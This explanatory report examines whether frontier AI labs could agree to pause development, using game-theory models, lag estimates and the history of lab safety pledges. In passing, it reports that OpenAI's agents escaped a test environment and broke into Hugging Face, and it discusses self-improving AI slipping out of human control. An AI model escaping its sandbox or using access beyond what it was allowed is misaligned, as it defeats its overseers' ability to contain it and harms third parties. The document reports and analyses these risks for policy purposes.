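# Can AI Labs Agree Among Themselves to Pause? Private Talks, One-Sided Restraint and Verifiable Agreements

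## What it would mean for AI labs to agree on a pause

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and during 2026 many of their leaders and employees came to think the work is moving too fast. One remedy under discussion is a pause, a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. The companies might be able to arrange this by talking to one another, or it might take laws, inspectors and treaties. Which of these is true depends partly on facts about the companies and partly on what "pause" and "agree" mean, because people use both words for several different things.

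### The labs and the gaps between them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in late November 2026 as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The American companies xAI (also called SpaceXAI), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own large models.

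AI labs often displace each other at the top of model rankings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already replaced with a newer version.

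The best Chinese model on the same index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Korea Times article also lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the leading Chinese developers. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

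How far behind is China, in time? Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of fourteen, on data that run to about the start of 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute looked at the same model and others and got four to seven, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag may be growing towards nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American labs have made their models harder to copy. (It also cites an Epoch figure of six to seven months as if it covered intelligence in general. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured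 only cybersecurity skills.)

Bloomberg Intelligence gave a very different estimate in October, putting the gap at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But that figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and a small difference in scores can still represent many months of work. A gap of four to nine months seems a fair estimate for the end of 2026.

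These numbers determine which companies any agreement would need to include. Three companies could slow the front of the field, but not for long unless the companies a few months behind them slowed too. Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Why slow down at all

The reason labs now give most often for a pause is recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI systems designing and building their own successors without human involvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Labs now report partial versions of this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of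 May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small AI training program. Its model made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. People still choose which problems to work on, and models remain well behind them at this. If models caught up, the pace of progress would depend only on compute (the computing power used to train and run models) and on how efficiently AI systems learned to use it. Small faults in a model's aims could then compound as each generation built the next, until people lost control.

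How close this is is a matter of judgement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a chance above 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in it alongside sincere belief. But OpenAI also published concerns in December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted, and it has since announced that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

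### What stops, and what carries on

Pacing is milder than a pause. It means slowing capability gains without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. A lab could sincerely support pacing and still refuse any pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. The 1,200 or more lab employees who signed a July statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" did not ask for a stop or a pause either, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. News coverage tends to treat pacing and pausing as the same thing.

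Labs would also have to agree on which activity stops. Most people have training in mind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In a halt to release, the lab finishes the model but withholds it or lets only a few customers have it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI supplies its GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. Such holds protect the public from misuse of a particular model, but they do little to slow the lab.

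A lab that holds back a model's release can still use the model itself. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, which was still unavailable to the public in early April. The median respondent estimated that they were producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. A pause on release would not have stopped any of that work, and might even have widened the company's lead, because its rivals couldn't use the model. Anyone mainly worried about recursive self-improvement therefore has to care about internal use at least as much as release. Halting only training would leave a similar gap, since a lab could keep its existing agents working on research and end the pause with better methods ready to use.

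Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Two labs could announce support for "a pause" and still disagree on all three.

### Four routes to restraint

The simplest route is a unilateral pause, in which one lab stops whatever the others do. OpenAI's partial halt in July was a small example. Anthropic concedes that a lab could do this immediately, but thinks it would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who the front-runner is. Some one-sided steps are less demanding than stopping. Amodei has committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a lab with employee-like access. These evaluators don't slow anything by themselves, but they would make later promises easier to check.

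A lab can also make a conditional commitment, promising to pause if the other leading labs verifiably do the same. Anthropic has come close to this, writing that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and if systems existed to verify that they had. Conditional commitments are attractive because no lab has to go first and lose ground. But several labs could hold such promises for years while each waits for the others to act and for somebody to build the means of verification (checks that let each party confirm that the others are keeping to the agreement).

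The labs could instead negotiate and sign a private deal among themselves. In one step of Amodei's plan, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

A public authority could also bind all the labs, through national law, a treaty or both. "Pacing the Frontier", a call from AI lab employees, leans this way. It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Only this route can bind a lab that doesn't want to take part. It is also the slowest, and a worldwide pause would require the US and Chinese governments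 to want the same thing.

Work on one route can help with another. A private deal might serve as the draft of a law, and embedded evaluators might become inspectors.

### Talking to the labs one at a time

Proposals to persuade the labs through bilateral talks take two forms. In one, an outsider such as a campaigner, funder or respected scientist visits each lab in turn and tries to persuade its leaders to pause. If this works, each lab makes a separate promise to the outsider rather than to the other labs. In the other, the labs negotiate directly in pairs, without a third party that can bind them.

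The number of possible two-lab agreements grows quickly as more labs are included. Three leading labs make three pairs, the seven American developers that Gul names make twenty-one, and adding Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba brings the total to fifty-five. The labs wouldn't need to negotiate all of these separately, since a good agreement between two labs could be extended to a third. But each pair would be negotiating with other companies in mind. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down, Google could take the lead without breaking any promise.

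Talks give nobody power over a lab that refuses to join, or over one that joins and then cheats. A formal contract would go a little further because a court could in principle enforce it, but only against a company that had signed it, and only if competition law allowed it.

A lab might cheat even on a slowdown it wanted, because slowing down is a collective action problem, in which a group would be better off if all its members held back but each member has its own reason not to. A lab's leaders may sincerely prefer that everyone slow down rather than race. They may also expect that if they alone slow down, they will lose customers, staff and investors while the other labs keep racing. And if the others do stop, a lab that secretly continues could take the lead. Cheating is more tempting when it is hard to detect, and Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than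 missile silos.

People inside the labs describe their position in similar terms. "Pacing the Frontier" says that no lab can ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. People can believe all this and still keep training new models. Game theorists distinguish several situations of this type, and talk alone helps much more in some than in others.

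### Three positions

Some people think voluntary coordination can work, or can at least start now. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties can verify. The letter did not offer this as a replacement for government action, but argued that AI is advancing quickly and everyone should do what they can in the meantime. The case has some force because there are few leading labs, many of their senior people share the same fear, and a company can change its own policy in a week. But it depends on the labs keeping their word when doing so becomes expensive.

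Others think only binding, verified rules would be enough. Some want much more than a pause: a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One reason for wanting binding rules is distrust of the companies. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, has accused technology firms of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Another reason is the collective action problem, since even honest labs would want proof that their rivals had stopped. This camp has to show that governments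 would agree to such rules and that inspectors could enforce them.

A third group thinks a slowdown is unwise no matter who arranges it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the geopolitical case, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took the success of Kimi K3 as evidence that the country cannot risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Bessent's stated objection is to a pause that China does not join, so a verified agreement that included China would answer it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the US fear of losing its lead reflects the size of that lead at all. Chinese models have trailed on the main capability measures throughout, and when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, nobody had a clear answer.

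Other objections would apply even to a pause that every lab kept. Slower AI may mean later cures and slower growth. Amodei, who wants pacing, acknowledges this; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on AI. It is also unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that will see little point in a pause, even if every lab keeps to it.

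No group of frontier labs has yet paused together, so the evidence is indirect. It includes theory about when rivals keep a bargain that nobody enforces, and the record of what labs did after earlier appeals and pledges and what their own talks produced in 2026. Competition law affects what labs may agree to, and engineering work on chips and data centres helps show what anyone could check. The labs' own conduct is the most relevant evidence, but the talks cover only a few months. Arms control offers decades of experience, including successes such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Anthropic cites as grounds for hope. But the treaty's inspectors were counting missiles, and the methods and trust they relied on took decades to build.

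## What game theory says about a deal between rivals

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can distinguish situations where a sincere promise is enough from those where it isn't. It also gives a rough idea of how quickly someone would have to catch a cheat, but it can't predict what Anthropic or Google will do next year.

### Two games that look alike

In this example, two labs, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The table below shows invented payoffs, with A's first in each pair and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

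| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI labs, A and B, each chooses whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 for racing and 3 for holding back. If B races, A gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, even though they would get 3 each if both held back.

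In a version of the game that changes only one payoff, a lab that races alone gets 2 instead of 5. The payoff might be lower because the lab's leaders think that a lone lead would earn them little, or that they would probably lose control of whatever they built.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

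Talking doesn't help the first pair of labs. If B promises to hold back and A believes it, A races, because racing while B holds back gives it a payoff of 5. B would also make the promise whatever it intended to do, so A learns nothing from it. In the assurance game, believing B's promise makes A want to hold back too, and once A does, B wants to keep its word, so nobody has to enforce the deal.

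Even here, a lab that has already decided to race gains if its rival holds back (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), so it too has a reason to promise to hold back. Talk works best when each lab is unsure only about what the other will do, and less well when it is unsure about what the other wants. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing however confident it is that B will hold back.

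Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, they are in an assurance game, and each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The same two labs could therefore move from the first game to the second over a few years as the danger grows. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks sound like an assurance game, but executives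 can say such things in public without committing to anything.

### What makes restraint likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is the fullest early application of these ideas to AI companies. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. They were writing about whether competing developers would spend enough on safety, security and checks on social impact, rather than about a pause, and they worried about a race to the bottom. In such a race, one company cuts its safety work to go faster, and the others, now expected to rank lower, cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up in about the same order as before, with more dangerous products.

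They start from a two-by-two table like the ones above and ask when cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting. Defecting here means failing to develop responsibly, whatever the other side does. The answer depends on five factors. The last two columns of the table below apply each factor to the assurance game, where a lab needs to be more than 50% confident in its rival before it holds back.

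| Factor | Meaning | Example of a change | Confidence then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | Confidence itself rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | A mutual race is worse | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

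The same small improvements help much less in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 4 in the first table, a lab still gets 5 by racing alone, and both labs still race. Askell and colleagues point out that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

Trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing, so a company that visibly trusts its rival less should expect less trust in return. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small cut in safety work can then change who wins. Repeated dealings help, since a company can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. But if AI progress is very fast, the companies may in effect deal with each other only once.

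Their examples from other industries help show whether companies can manage this alone. Drug companies also profit from being early, but they generally don't compete by cutting safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive. Of two American attempts at industry self-regulation, observers generally rate the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties. A pause would require much more of companies than either programme did, because neither involved stopping work on the main product.

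The analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to going first, though the authors acknowledge that latecomers do better in many markets. They also don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to study a bad case.

### How fast someone must catch a cheat

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can sustain cooperation if they play repeatedly and detect cheating soon enough. The following example treats the payoffs in the first table as monthly amounts. A lab receives T = 5 while it cheats undetected, R = 3 when both labs show restraint and P = 1 when both race. Each lab values a payoff next month at δ = 0.95 times the same payoff this month. If one lab cheats, its rival finds out after L months, and both then race permanently.

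A lab that keeps to the deal gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T for L months and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, and 0.95 compounded monthly falls to 0.5 after about 13.5 months. So the deal holds if each lab expects its rival to discover cheating within that time. This limit depends heavily on δ. It is 69 months if δ is 0.99 and under 7 if δ is 0.90. Besides impatience, a lab's δ reflects the chance that the game ends. If its leaders think there is a 5% chance each month that someone wins outright and ends the game, they should discount the future by about 5% a month. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to break a deal, even though they also have more reason to want one.

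*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. The risk of disaster appears once the leading firm's technology runs ahead of safety. At low risk, no agreement to pace development holds, however good the monitoring. At high risk, an agreement can hold even if each firm learns of the other's progress after a long delay. At intermediate risk, it holds only if the delay stays below a maximum, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead that lasts after its rival finds out. Embedded evaluators could help by shortening the delay.

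In that middle range, a small loss can be enough to keep a race going. In one numerical example, a leader that eases off while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once. Both firms would do better if both eased off, but neither does because easing off alone would lower its payoff.

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* also covers firms that suspect their rival might never stop, even if that would be irrational. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can undo an agreement to stop together, because each firm is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If detection is much faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

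### A pact between two labs among five

Suppose the two labs in the example sign a deal while a third keeps racing and takes some of their customers and staff. If that cuts R from 3 to 2, with T and P unchanged, the right-hand side of the condition rises to 3/4, and the time allowed for detection falls from 13.5 months to about 5.6. If R falls below P, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and no deal holds, even with instant detection. Both labs would then rather race than keep the deal, even if they trusted each other.

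An outsider does this damage only if it hurts a restrained lab more than a racing one. If it took one point off all three payoffs, the limit would stay at 13.5 months. So the two labs should care most about outsiders close enough to take the lead while the pair slows down, as Google could if Anthropic and OpenAI made a pact. A pact that included Google would have several months before the Chinese labs caught up. If five labs were at the front and only two were in the pact, each of the other three could lower R, and the two would have to monitor each other better to compensate.

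In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. Each lab keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and both effects grow with the number of labs. In the model, two labs put 11% of their compute into making AI more capable, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. It would be 6% if one rule bound every lab and maximised their joint profits.

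Those percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the model so that three labs would race at the assumed speed, so the differences between the percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of a pact between two of the five labs, but the formula for total risk allows a rough estimate. If two labs adopted the slow pace of the common rule and the other three kept racing at full speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 81% to about 64%, so most of the benefit of a common rule would come from the labs that would be hardest to sign up.

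In this model, whether the other three labs slow down in response depends on the size of the prize for winning. With three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab has anyway. With five labs, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times that amount.

Gan concludes that even a pledge by every lab would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again, but the model is too limited to show this. The deal in the detection example survives because labs can watch their rivals and retaliate. Labs in Gan's model can't do this, because each picks one research share and sticks to it. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other and find that pacing can last, but their model has only two firms. Neither model covers several labs that can watch one another and respond.

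### When two states choose whether to pause

In a third model, the players are countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. Pausing lets a state make its work fully safe but slows it down. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers.

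Four quantities decide what happens:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to tell in advance who would win.

The model has four possible cases, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. Trust is an assurance game, in which it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any promise. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is confident that it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win.

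Under the published formulas, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty will both race if they think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 they pause regardless. If the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. So both states move towards a pause when they fear catastrophe more, or when winning becomes less valuable or less certain. For equal states, the range between the boundaries, where talk could make the difference, is wide.

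A gap between the states makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for worrying about the laggard. In each round of its game, two players choose between a safe move, which costs a little and takes them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes them a step and a half. There is a large prize at the end. The paper reports that falling behind drove players towards the unsafe move.

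The Leuven model overstates the case for a pause by assuming that when both states pause, each keeps the same chance of winning and the catastrophe risk disappears, so delay has no downside. The model's uncertainty is also narrower than its name suggests, because one of the two states always wins. The paper gives the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence as a reason for including uncertainty, but its calculations omit that possibility.

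It is unclear whether these results carry over to labs. A lab may gain less from winning than a superpower would, since customers can switch to a later model, and a smaller gain favours a pause. But a company may also take less of the damage into account. Askell and colleagues observe that a firm can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

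All of this assumes that the payoffs and the time available to detect cheating are fixed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that this time would shrink during a pause. In the paper's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop developing more capable AI but keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's unused research capacity doubles about once a year. A country that starts cheating late in the pause can therefore do research much faster than if it had started early.

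At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its earlier progress came from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less to pick up as it gets closer. If both countries honor the pause for a year, the secret work needed falls to 8.61 months, and after two years it falls to 5.74. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this change.

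Gan then adds a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. At the start, monitoring needs only a 32% chance of discovering secret work in time to deter cheating. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance, and that costs more. They will pay no more than they gain from avoiding a race. In the main example, the cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for the inspections. The pause in the example was meant to last three years, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes five.

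The estimate of month 18.9 is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If restarting work after discovering cheating takes two months, the date moves to month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months instead of every six, so a deal that limited new chips as well as training should last longer. Sharing safety research on equal terms moves the date to month 25.5.

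Two assumptions matter more than these. The first, in the main example, is that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the *leader* cheats, even though the leader's compute is growing too. If that time also shrinks, and a year of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, the date moves forward to month 12.4. The second is that being overtaken is a disaster in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that did not respond for the whole three years while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. If only the finish matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and how long the leader has to respond hardly matters.

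Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader but no help from the leader's methods, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost no agreement could begin. Between complete equals, whether an agreement is possible depends on how big a lead is decisive. If six months is enough, again no agreement is possible. Gan writes about countries, but the American labs that keep overtaking each other at the top of the rankings look more like close rivals than like a clear leader and follower. If the reasoning carries over to them, they would need quick and cheap monitoring from the start.

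Every deal of this kind relies on the threat that a betrayed party will go back to racing, and the people most frightened of AI may be the least able to make that threat believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk of catastrophe from a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out the threat, so the follower has no reason to fear it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing survivable enough, and by month 10.4 there is no time left. The illustrative detection example has the same weakness, since it assumes that both labs race permanently after discovery.

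### Whose payoffs?

None of these papers measured a payoff. They chose numbers, or fitted them to a scenario, and worked out the consequences. The results are useful, but mathematics can't determine whether the first table or the second applies, because that depends on whether a lab's leaders would rather race alone than share a pause. Leaders may care about profit, being the ones to build the technology, their employees' opinion of them or not killing anyone. A lab's board, investors and researchers may also want different things.

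Labs may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A's leaders think racing is likely to end badly, so A has the payoffs of an assurance game, while B's leaders think the risk is small, so B has those of a prisoner's dilemma. B then races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. Honest conversation doesn't help, because A learns only that B will race. B also has a reason to exaggerate its worry, because A might hold back if it thought B was worried too. Evidence about the risk could do more than any promise, if both labs accept that evidence.

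Payoffs that make a deal possible don't guarantee one. In Gan's agreement game, the Trust world and the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible. Which equilibrium rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and those expectations come largely from the other's past behavior.

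## What public appeals and voluntary pledges achieved up to August 2026

Between 2018 and August 2026, campaigners, governments and the labs' own staff repeatedly asked for restraint, and the labs made several written promises about when they would stop. A lab deciding whether to trust its rivals can look at the results of these appeals and promises. The evidence is observational, however. We can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without that year's open letter, and we can only compare what a lab did after a promise with what it would probably have done anyway. Promises are most informative when keeping them requires a lab to give up something significant, and few of these promises reached that point.

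### Promises from 2018 to 2024

The earliest pledge is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

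OpenAI has never invoked this clause. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Anthropic's models have since passed OpenAI's in some rankings, and people at both companies expect AI to be doing much of their research by 2028. That looks like the kind of situation the clause was meant for. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how close it is to AGI, so it can keep competing without clearly breaking its pledge.

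In an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs couldn't arrange it quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI in July.

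No lab released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The labs were between models, so the lack of releases doesn't show that the letter worked. The letter may have helped prompt the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held that November, but GPT-4 itself had also alarmed people.

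Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Its members work on safety research and shared good practice and exchange information about threats. The forum showed that these rivals could run a joint organisation, but its founding aims included no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. On paper this is a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. But each company sets its own level and decides whether a model has reached it.

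Many companies did publish frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven besides Anthropic's. The Seoul pledge didn't prompt all of them, because OpenAI had published its own the previous December. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on these documents, which is probably the most lasting result of any pledge in this period. But the laws mainly made companies publish their plans, which they can do without slowing down.

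Voluntary pledges to pause came closest to a public test in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's policy pledges to pause development at a "critical" risk level until the company has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside safety experts thought the incident might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved and restricted access to it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so because of its pledge or would have done so without one.

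### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because the company has published every version and explained most of the changes. The policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the policy implicitly required it to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. It repeated this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. The requirement always had an exception, which grew over time.

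| Version | When Anthropic would pause | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A rival reaches, or will soon reach, the same danger level without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only in specified situations that depend on competitors | None needed |

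As late as May 2025, the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exceptions were easy to miss, and many readers thought the commitment was unconditional.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards the policy called for, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build these safeguards and that their cost was reasonable. That same month, it also dropped the requirement that its security withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

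The next levels would have been much more burdensome. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and the general promise to pause.

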